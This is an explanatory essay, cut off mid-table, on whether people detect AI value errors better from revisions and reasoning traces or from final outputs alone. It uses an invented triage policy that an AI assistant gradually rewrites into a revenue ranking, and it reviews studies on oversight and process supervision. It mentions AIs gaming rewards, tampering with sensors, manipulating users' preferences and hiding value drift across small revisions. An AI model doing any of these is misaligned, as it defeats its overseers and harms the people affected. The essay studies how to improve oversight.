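# Do people catch value errors better when they see the revisions or only the final output?

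## What is being compared and how detection is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system does and step in when something looks wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. Much of this oversight consists of reading what the system produces when someone asks it for a document, a piece of code or a decision. The reader can check only the final output, meaning the finished text, code, decision or answer, or can also check the drafts, edits, reasoning or actions that led to it. It is an open question which of the two makes people better at noticing that the work serves the wrong purpose.

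Take an invented case. A hospital's triage policy, the rule that decides which patients staff see first, ranks people by clinical urgency and breaks ties by time of arrival. The hospital asks an AI assistant to tidy the policy so that scheduling software can apply it. The assistant makes six revisions (a revision is one change from an earlier version to a later one) and has a reason for each:

1. It turns the urgency categories into points, so that the software can sort the list.
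2. It adds points for the expected benefit of treatment, so that scarce beds go to the patients they help most.
3. It multiplies the total by the patient's chance of completing treatment, because abandoned treatment wastes a bed.
4. It estimates that chance from insurance approval, the most complete field in the patient records.
5. It measures benefit by the price of the treatment, because every treatment has one.
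6. It removes the urgency points, because sicker patients tend to need more expensive treatment and the score was counting severity twice.

The remaining criterion is the chance that an insurer approves the treatment multiplied by its price, which is expected revenue. The policy never uses the word "revenue", but it now puts a stroke patient without insurance behind an insured patient with a torn knee ligament.

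### What the reviewer sees

With the final output alone, the reviewer reads a short rule that tells staff to rank patients by a "care completion score", the chance of completing an approved treatment times its price. The reviewer has enough information to object, but only after working out that this score is expected revenue. Nothing in the output shows that the rule once included urgency.

A diff shows what someone added, removed or altered between two versions. After the sixth revision, the diff from the previous version shows only the deletion of the urgency points. It does not show the redefinitions of "benefit" and "chance of completing treatment" because those happened earlier. A reviewer who has read all six diffs in order has seen every change, but only one at a time. A cumulative diff instead compares the current version with a fixed original. Here it would show "clinical urgency"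 struck out and replaced with "insurance approval" and "price". This seems to be the most revealing display for this fault, which matters if a series of small steps can hide a gradual change.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model produces before or alongside its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the form in which users see it, which might be a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a list of subproblems. For the triage policy, the trace would contain the assistant's reasons, such as that billing data cover every treatment, so price is a consistent stand-in for benefit. The trace gives the reviewer the most information about why the policy changed, but it also consists largely of arguments for accepting the result.

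An action log records what an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by operating software itself) did, such as the pages it opened, the files it changed and the commands it ran. In the triage case, a single line recording a query to the billing database could reveal the problem if the reviewer wondered why a triage policy needed billing data, but real logs bury such lines among many others. Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that works in a web browser, lists the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use it. Nine complained that the material was verbose, repetitive or hard to tie to meaningful steps. Three asked for a clearer view of what had changed from the previous plan to the new one, in effect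 a diff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that overseers must also review the tools an agent selects, the inputs it passes to them and its exchanges with other components. They argue that agents generate all this faster than an overseer can meaningfully review it.

### What counts as a value error

An output has a value error when it serves a goal, norm or priority that the person responsible would reject, even if its facts and logic are sound. In the triage case, the prices are correct, the score follows from the policy, and the software sorts the list as instructed. A wrong price for a hip replacement would be a factual error. A worked example in the policy that put the lower of two scores first would be a logical error, and software that sorted the whole list in reverse would have a coding error. An outsider with the price list and the policy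 could find any of these errors without knowing what the hospital cares about.

Value errors and factual errors are not always easy to separate. Revision 5 relies on the dubious factual claim that price tracks benefit. One way to check for a value error is to assume that all the assistant's factual claims are true and ask whether the hospital would still object. The hospital would still object if it has promised to treat the most urgent cases first.

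Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between technical failures and normative risks, where a system's behavior is unfair, discriminatory, degrading or invasive of privacy. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of a career-advice chatbot at a large European employment service, looking for characteristics of its outputs that undermined a core value. The chatbot technically avoided discrimination by suggesting a variety of careers, but its recommendations subtly reinforced gender stereotypes. The researchers found 32 kinds of misalignment in 593 ethically sensitive outputs. Their category is wider than value error as defined above because they count truthfulness as a value, so it includes plain factual mistakes.

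Value errors cause the most trouble in scoring. The triage policy can be checked only against what the hospital, or somebody with authority over it, wants, whereas an arithmetic problem has an answer key. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat both inaccuracy and unfairness as errors that an overseer might detect, but point out that anyone studying the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. Under a different standard, the same output can go from faulty to sound, which changes a reviewer's score even though the reviewer has done nothing differently.

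Reviewers disagree with one another, too. One task in the Magentic-UI study was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. Participants also changed what they were asking for as the agent worked. In *Co-Constructing Alignment (2026)*, people kept diaries of chatbot exchanges that struck them as misaligned. The paper traces what they recorded to their expectations and experience. Some participants had no misalignment to report.

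One response is to leave such material out. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate (2026)* tests models by having them make an edit and then reverse it, which works only if there is one correct way to reverse it. A request to "improve the writing style" has many valid results, so this method cannot score it, and the hospital's request to tidy a policy is much the same. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, included moral scenarios and took the correct verdicts from an existing benchmark, while acknowledging that the ground truth is ambiguous. But they asked their 800 participants whether the model's reasoning contained a factual or logical error, not whether it served the wrong priority.

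Suppose the hospital's board has stated in writing that urgency comes first. A reviewer who passes the revenue formula has then missed an error, and the miss is scored the same whether the reviewer overlooked the formula or understood and approved it. A better display might prevent the oversight, but it probably would not do much to prevent knowing approval.

### Counting catches and false alarms

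Now suppose that reviewers look at 100 outputs, of which 20 contain a value error and 80 are sound, and flag the ones they think faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs they flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they flag. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, so in this set-up its rate is simply one minus the hit rate. With invented numbers for two displays:

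| | Final outputs only | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 40% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Reviewers who see the revisions catch 50% more errors, but they also flag three times as many sound outputs. The hit rate reflects only the errors caught, so a reviewer who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing flawed outputs from sound ones.

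Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for studying judgments under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell faulty from sound from the general readiness to flag. Imagine that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for faulty outputs than for sound ones. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer flags whatever falls above a personal threshold. In the basic model, which gives the two curves the same width, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making (2019)* defines d′ as the distance between their means in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart. The formula is

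d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a standard normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. Half gives zero, and smaller proportions give negative scores. With final outputs, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.03. With steps shown, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 0.78. The reviewers catch more errors and discriminate worse. Had they kept their original discrimination and merely flagged more freely, up to the same 24 false alarms, they would have caught about 14 of the 20 faulty outputs instead of 12.

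If the curves differ in width, d′ can change even when only the threshold has changed. A real study with one judgment per output would need far more than 20 faulty outputs to establish a gap of 0.25.

A lower d′ also doesn't determine which display the hospital should use. Showing the steps produces four more catches and sixteen more false alarms. That is better overall if a missed error is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true for a triage policy.

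Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also measured the threshold, using the formula c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A lower c means people say yes more readily. In the invented example, c falls from 0.77 to 0.14. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who got a recommendation had a lower threshold than those who worked alone, and the gap was widest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Saying yes in that task meant seeing a theme, not flagging a mistake by the AI, so the direction of the shift does not carry over to reviewing. The experiment does show that a display can change how much evidence people require before saying yes, even when their accuracy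 looks the same.

Accuracy can also make detection look worse than it is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. When the evidence did not indicate which restaurant it concerned, going from no description to a detailed one raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but the hit rate rose from 98.6% to 100% and d′ from 2.42 to 2.66. The auditors had become more suspicious but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. However, they were AI models and always had the evidence against each faulty recommendation in front of them, so the study leaves open how people would do with a less obvious fault.

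A flag can also be right by accident. Someone might reject the triage policy over its formatting and still be scored as a hit. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain that research on overseeing AI has mostly counted correct verdicts and paid far less attention to whether judges find the real flaw. Chen and colleagues checked this, and in 98% of hits the auditor named the criterion the recommendation violated. For a value error, the equivalent would be to say which priority the output serves and why the hospital would reject it.

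### Three positions and no direct test

Some argue that seeing the steps helps people detect errors, because the steps expose faults that the finished work conceals. Mitchell and colleagues argue this for agents, whose errors they think reviewers cannot reliably catch from the output alone. Process supervision (training or judging a system by feedback on each step) has a similar rationale. If this view is right, d′ should be higher when people see the steps.

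The opposing position is that showing the steps mainly raises trust, because a plausible account makes people more willing to accept a result, whether or not it is right. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge (2025)*, which states the increase in trust in its title, compared no reasoning with brief and extensive reasoning in a hiring experiment. If only trust changes, reviewers should flag fewer of both correct and faulty outputs, so hits and false alarms should fall together.

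The remaining position is that seeing the steps helps only when they are easy to check, because people skip checks that take too much effort. Lim and colleagues adopt this idea from earlier work on explanations. It predicts, for example, that a short cumulative diff would raise d′, but that forty pages of action log would raise it little or not at all.

No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions on value errors. A new search in December 2026 found none in which one group sees the revisions, another sees only the final output, and both look for value errors. The closest is the study by Lim and colleagues, in which 50 people recruited through university classes examined six formats of AI reasoning. False-alarm rates ranged from 7.7% for a plain chain of steps to 20.8% for a breakdown into subproblems, so the format matters. But the planted errors were wrong calculations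 and false premises, not value errors. The direct-answer format also wasn't a true final-output condition, because the method requires a visible step in which to plant the error.

Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* reports a larger experiment by the software company, in which 903 office workers reviewed a draft proposal with two fundamental flaws. Some saw a rough version and others saw one that AI had polished. The experiment compared levels of polish, and nobody saw how either version was produced. Park and colleagues' study of moral judgments is the closest in subject matter, but all its participants saw the model's reasoning, so no group judged from the verdict alone.

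## The case for showing the steps

Anyone who reads the finished triage policy has to work out that the "care completion score" is really expected revenue. Anyone who reads the revisions comes to a line that deletes clinical urgency, and needs no arithmetic to see that something has gone wrong. The case for showing people the steps rests on differences like this. A step is smaller than the whole, so it should take less work to judge, and it can look bad even when the result looks fine. A reviewer who objects to a particular step can also tell the hospital where to start repairs. (Restoring the urgency points would only be a start, because revisions 4 and 5 would still reward insurance approval and high prices.)

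Stuhlmüller and Byun give a general version of the argument in *The spectrum* (2022), a post for the research organization Ought. They observe that people often trust a result because they understand how someone arrived at it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had seen very similar telescopes succeed.

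The post gives two reasons to judge an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. First, outcomes may not be available. For example, nobody can check a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects without waiting for them. Second, people can usually measure only whether an outcome seems good, so a capable system may learn to make things seem good, for instance by tampering with sensors. If the hospital had judged its assistant by the share of admitted patients who complete treatment, the revenue formula would probably have scored well, because it favors people whose insurers have agreed to pay.

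Showing the steps works only if someone breaks a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought uses the example of a literature review, in which a reader asks of each study whether it addresses the question, whether it is a randomized trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. The triage revisions meet this condition only partly. Revision 5, which measures benefit by price, looks dubious on its own. But the assistant's argument for revision 6 is that the score counts severity twice, which is true only because revision 5 introduced prices. A reviewer who doesn't know this can see that revision 6 removes urgency, but can't properly answer the argument for removing it.

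Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its results almost always performs best on any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing developed this way. A reader of Ought's post on the forum LessWrong replied that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. That seems a good reply for value errors. If the hospital wrote down that urgency comes first and tried the finished rule on an uninsured stroke patient, it would find the fault without reading any revisions, though the steps matter more when nobody has thought of the right test.

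### How the two kinds of feedback work

Most of the experimental evidence for this position comes from training AI models to do mathematics. Researchers compare process supervision with outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result only. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes many step-by-step solutions to problems with known answers.
2. Under outcome supervision, a program compares each final answer with the answer key and labels the whole solution right or wrong. Under process supervision, a person reads the solution and marks the first wrong step.
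3. The researchers train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict these labels for solutions it has not seen.
4. The first model writes many solutions to a new problem, and the reward model ranks them. The system submits the one at the top.

Researchers can also use the reward model's scores to train the first model further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the two kinds of reward in their general form:

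outcome reward = 1 if the checker accepts the final answer, otherwise 0

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r_t is the score for step t, given the problem and the steps up to that point.

To rank whole solutions, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) combines the reward model's step scores into a single number by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 give a solution a score of 0.87. If the third step gets 0.20 instead, the score falls to 0.18, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Multiplication also penalizes length slightly. Twenty steps at 0.98 score 0.67, less than the 0.77 for five steps at 0.95.

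### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right final answer came with at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the steps.

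| Training and ranking | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained on human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Trained on final answers, outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Trained on human-written solutions, outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained on human-written solutions, process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

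Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct final answers as training on the reasoning steps, and it needed far less human input. But it left many more errors in the reasoning. In one problem, the task was to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's answer, 12, was correct, but its reasoning included the claims that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day. A program that checks only the final answer would mark this solution correct.

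The outcome reward models agreed with labels for the correctness of steps 85% of the time, but with labels for the final answer only 77% of the time, even though they were trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than computing the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Wrong steps rarely produce right answers in mathematics, but in other domains bad conduct can improve the measured result. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

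The best argument for applying the idea to value errors is probably that it guards against manipulation. An assistant that steers people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy will score well in a satisfaction survey, and surveying more people won't correct for this. If supervisors instead rate each action when it happens, the assistant gains nothing in training from the later change in preferences. Uesato and colleagues list this among the motivations that nobody had yet tested. Their own experiment could not test it because it used arithmetic problems, which don't involve a person whose preferences could be changed.

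Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a larger benefit with harder problems and much more feedback. Their labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that their current reward model rated highly, because these exposed the model's mistakes. When the resulting process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

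The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison was not quite fair. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data they tried. They think it had looked no better in the earlier study because Uesato and colleagues had collected too few step labels.

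The labelers in this experiment stopped at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues point out that, for a correct solution, both kinds of supervision show that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where it is. So the gain came from the information about where the errors were. With outcome labels alone, the reward model has to infer which part of a long solution went wrong, which is hard when most solutions to difficult problems contain some mistake.

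### Does step feedback contain anything extra?

A theoretical result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) casts doubt on whether this advantage is fundamental. It concerns a learner who sees every step of many past attempts but only a total score for each attempt. The learner looks for a rule that scores individual steps so that the scores add up to the observed totals. This can work for the same reason that someone could deduce the price of each item from enough supermarket receipts that list the items but give only the total.

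Their theorem limits how far the learned rule can be off when it predicts the average total score of a new strategy:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps and n is the number of past attempts. C measures coverage and is large if the new strategy takes steps that the past attempts rarely took. |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and ≲ omits a constant. If the number of steps doubles, the learner needs about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This is a large increase, but earlier analyses relied on a measure of coverage for whole attempts that can grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data are not inherently much less informative, so any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the training methods.

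However, the theorem assumes that each total is the sum of the true scores of the steps. In the face-mask problem, such a total would include a penalty for the nonsense in the middle, but grading against an answer key would give full marks. Likewise, a thousand approvals from a reviewer who reads only the revenue formula and thinks it is fine would not reveal that price was the wrong measure of benefit. So the result weakens the claim that learners need feedback on every step, but not the claim that people may misjudge a finished product whose steps they would reject.

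More recent findings on process reward models are mixed. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that they help locate errors but cost far more to train, generalize less well to new domains and are easier to game, since a model can collect step rewards by writing "verbose but vacuous intermediate steps". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes process rewards as easier to exploit if badly specified. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared process and outcome rewards in a very small language model. Process rewards made individual steps more accurate but could destabilize the reasoning as a whole, and a mixture of both rewards worked well. Accuracy differed by about ten percentage points between process-only and outcome-only training, but this result came from single training runs and 45 test problems.

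Scoring each step can also reduce false alarms. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) used one reward model in two ways to predict which mathematics questions another model would find difficult. With step scores, the reward model caught 92% of the difficult questions, and 70% of the questions it flagged were difficult. With a single score for the whole solution, it caught 90%, but only 54% of the questions it flagged were difficult.

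*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to AI judges that write a critique before giving a verdict. These judges often reached the right verdict through flawed critiques, which is like rejecting the triage policy because of its formatting. The researchers scored the critiques by comparing them with human ones, and this worked better when they compared only the core arguments and ignored nitpicks.

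### What the human labelers could see

The percentages in these experiments describe trained models, not how many errors people notice. Fatigue doesn't affect how the models process later steps or solutions. People only supplied the labels, and the little that the studies report about them is less encouraging.

Both teams had to select their labelers carefully. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Uesato and colleagues required candidates to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 ended up in the pool. Their problems were at grade-school level, and in the main labeling task the annotators had a correct solution in front of them. For a hospital reviewer checking a triage policy, the closest equivalent is whatever the board has written down.

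The annotators also agreed much less when the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. When annotators looked for the first wrong step in the training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong, kappa was 0.915. When they judged whether all the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound, it was 0.34. They still agreed in 87% of these cases, but because most of the solutions were sound, chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The two tasks differ, and the 0.915 is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same data to remove unreliable annotators. Even so, it is plausible, as the researchers suggest, that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake, while a faulty step on the way to a right answer can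 be subtle.

The case for showing the steps depends on people recognizing bad steps behind good-looking results. Estimates of how often such errors occurred depended heavily on how many raters had to object. For the model with a 19.8% rate in the table above, the rate was 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough. The researchers also printed five randomly chosen solutions in which an annotator had found a fault. They considered one of these correct, because the annotator had objected to a blank line.

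A step that contains a value error might not count as wrong under these labeling schemes. Lightman and colleagues let labelers mark a step neutral if it was subtly misleading, or if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. "Measure benefit by price, because every treatment has a price" could easily be labeled neutral. When the researchers ranked solutions, they treated neutral steps as positive, which worked slightly better for getting mathematics problems right. To catch value errors, researchers would need to ask labelers a different question. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues say it is an open question whether process supervision extends even to finding errors in medicine, law or biology, where reasoning is less orderly than in mathematics.

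### Noticing an error and finding it

The study by Lim and colleagues is the most direct human test of this position. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logical problems in six formats and kept 27 that it solved correctly in all six. They planted a single error in some of the solutions to nine of these problems. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in the solutions to one problem, shown in all six formats in random order. They could choose the step with the error, say that there was no error, or say that they could not tell.

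| Format | Flagged a faulty solution | Chose the right step | Flagged a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain chain of steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several chains with a majority answer | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then execution (Plan-and-Solve) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
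| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

In cases where participants picked a particular step in a faulty solution, they chose the right one 95.5% of the time with the plain chain and 60.0% of the time with the direct answer. If this were the only result, it would be good evidence for showing the steps.

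But people noticed that something was wrong about equally often in both formats. The formula for discrimination from the previous section gives a d′ of about 2.9 for direct answers and 2.8 for plain chains. That difference means nothing with so few judgments, since one more missed error in a direct answer would have lowered that format's d′ to about 2.6. The false-alarm rates of 12.5% and 7.7% also differ by only one judgment, three against two. The chain of steps instead improved people's ability to say where the error was, which is also what step labels added for the reward models.

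Participants flagged more than 90% of the faulty solutions in every format, so there may have been little room for noticing to improve. Seeing the same problem six times probably helped, because someone who has read a sound version can spot a planted error by comparison without checking the reasoning. A reviewer at the hospital would not have five other versions of the policy to compare. A harder test, with one version per person, might show a difference in noticing that this one could not.

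The gap in locating errors is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but part of it may arise because a direct answer gives people little to point to. For factual problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the comparison between direct answers and plain chains is based on only six arithmetic and logic problems. The participants came from the principal investigator's courses and may have been unusually comfortable with this kind of puzzle.

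Not every display of steps helped. Plan-and-Solve, in which the model first states a plan and then carries it out, did no better than the direct answer at helping people find the error, and led to more false alarms. Yet 13 of the 50 participants voted it the most helpful format overall, more than chose any other. Ordered subproblems got the most votes for making errors easiest to locate, also 13, but led to the most false alarms. Designers who ask users which display they prefer could therefore pick a poor one. Participants were also more willing to rely on the plain chain than on the direct answer, which could be a drawback if the reasoning is wrong.

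People who find the faulty step also often fail to understand what is wrong with it. Of the 21 people who located the error in a plain chain, 10 correctly identified its type, but none of the 12 who located it in Plan-and-Solve did. In another part of the study, participants chose the step that mattered most for the answer, and their agreement was low in every format (between 0.11 and 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is a problem for the idea that people can judge a step on its own. To object to revision 5, a reviewer has to see that "benefit" is the part of the formula that decides who gets a bed.

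### When something points to the flaw

A model can also direct people's attention by criticizing the finished work. Like a good display of steps, a critique gives the reviewer a small claim to check instead of a large document, although it does not show the steps that led to the output.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave evaluators model-written critiques of the answers they were judging. Many of the answers were summaries of a text on a given topic. According to *FindTheFlaws*, evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than evaluators without help. They took about the same amount of time. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. Most of the additional flaws they found were missing content, and a smaller share were inaccuracies.

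The result suggests that people overlook flaws they would acknowledge if someone pointed them out. That is encouraging for the triage policy, where the reviewer presumably knows that urgency matters and just fails to notice that it is gone. However, the study mainly measured the number of critiques, so it is weaker evidence of how often evaluators criticized something that was fine. The model had also learned from the same pool of people it was helping. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their evaluators more careful at the task.

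False alarms are a clearer concern in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, for which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticize computer code. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. But the models also invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

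No direct replication of either study seems to exist. The closest later test had less encouraging results. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Everyone could talk to the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The improvement may have been too small to show up in the overall results because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, or doubts about correct answers may have canceled it out. In a second experiment, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, some with research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones.

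Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people who questioned a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The original researchers had suggested that cross-examining the model helped. In the new analysis, people who went beyond one exchange on factual questions were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the benefit could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as models come to know more than their evaluators. It might last longer for value errors, because the hospital's reviewer can know what the hospital has promised its patients even if the assistant knows far more about medicine and billing.

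## The case that visible reasoning mainly raises trust

In revision 5 of the triage policy, the assistant measures the benefit of a treatment by its price, explaining that every treatment has one. That is true, but it shows only that price is convenient to use. Critics of visible reasoning expect a reviewer to accept the revision more readily when it comes with this reason. If they are right, showing the steps could make value errors harder to catch, because every bad step comes with an argument in its favor. This could happen without the assistant deceiving anyone, simply because it gives the reasons people usually want from it.

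### Why reasons persuade

A fluent explanation can seem like evidence even when it supports a false answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, and showed them an AI system's answer. The answer was right half the time and came either alone or with a paragraph of explanation. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Answers alone scored below 3. With an explanation, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51.

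Reading an explanation can also feel like checking the answer. When a wrong answer came alone, 65.3% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. For right answers, the share fell from 71.4% to 28.2%. Some of this drop is harmless, since the obvious follow-up to an unexplained answer is to ask why. But participants who saw an explanation were no more likely to follow up on a wrong answer than on a right one. On average, having an explanation to read added no more than ten seconds to the time they spent on a question.

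People also seem to take length as a sign of quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were likely to be correct.

A reviewer who has read six revisions to a hospital's triage policy, each with a sensible-sounding reason, may feel finished without having compared the resulting rule with what the hospital wants.

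### Early experiments with explanations

Many studies from before today's chatbots found that people made better decisions with an AI's help if the AI explained its recommendations. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI was more accurate alone than with a person in nearly all of these studies. Anything that made people defer to the AI would therefore have improved the results.

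For a fairer test, they used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

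The exception was book reviews, where people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the correct answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. The hospital's reviewer would get no such feedback before patients had waited in the wrong order.

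Seeing how a model works can also make people miss mistakes without making them more trusting. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. In the version with New York prices, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't.

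Greater trust does not explain this well, because people did not follow a simple visible formula more closely than a complex hidden one for ordinary apartments. The researchers suspected that people failed to notice the odd layout because they had so many numbers to look at. When they added a message pointing it out, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. A reviewer who doesn't notice that urgency was deleted somewhere in six revisions might likewise have missed it because of overload rather than because the revisions were persuasive.

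### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

Seeing an AI's reasons could do the most damage when the reviewer knows something important that the AI has not considered. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Zenan Chen, Ruijiang Gao and Yingzhi Liang tested this by asking 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined who should be hired, with weights of 1.5 for personality fit, 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

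The AI had no information on personality fit. Participants didn't have it for the first 20 candidates either. For the next 20 they did, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Participants had ten past hiring decisions to learn from. They made their own decision about each candidate, looked at the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for every correct decision but did not find out during the task which ones were correct.

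One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another read a brief argument, for example that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and better education. The third read a longer version with three such arguments.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
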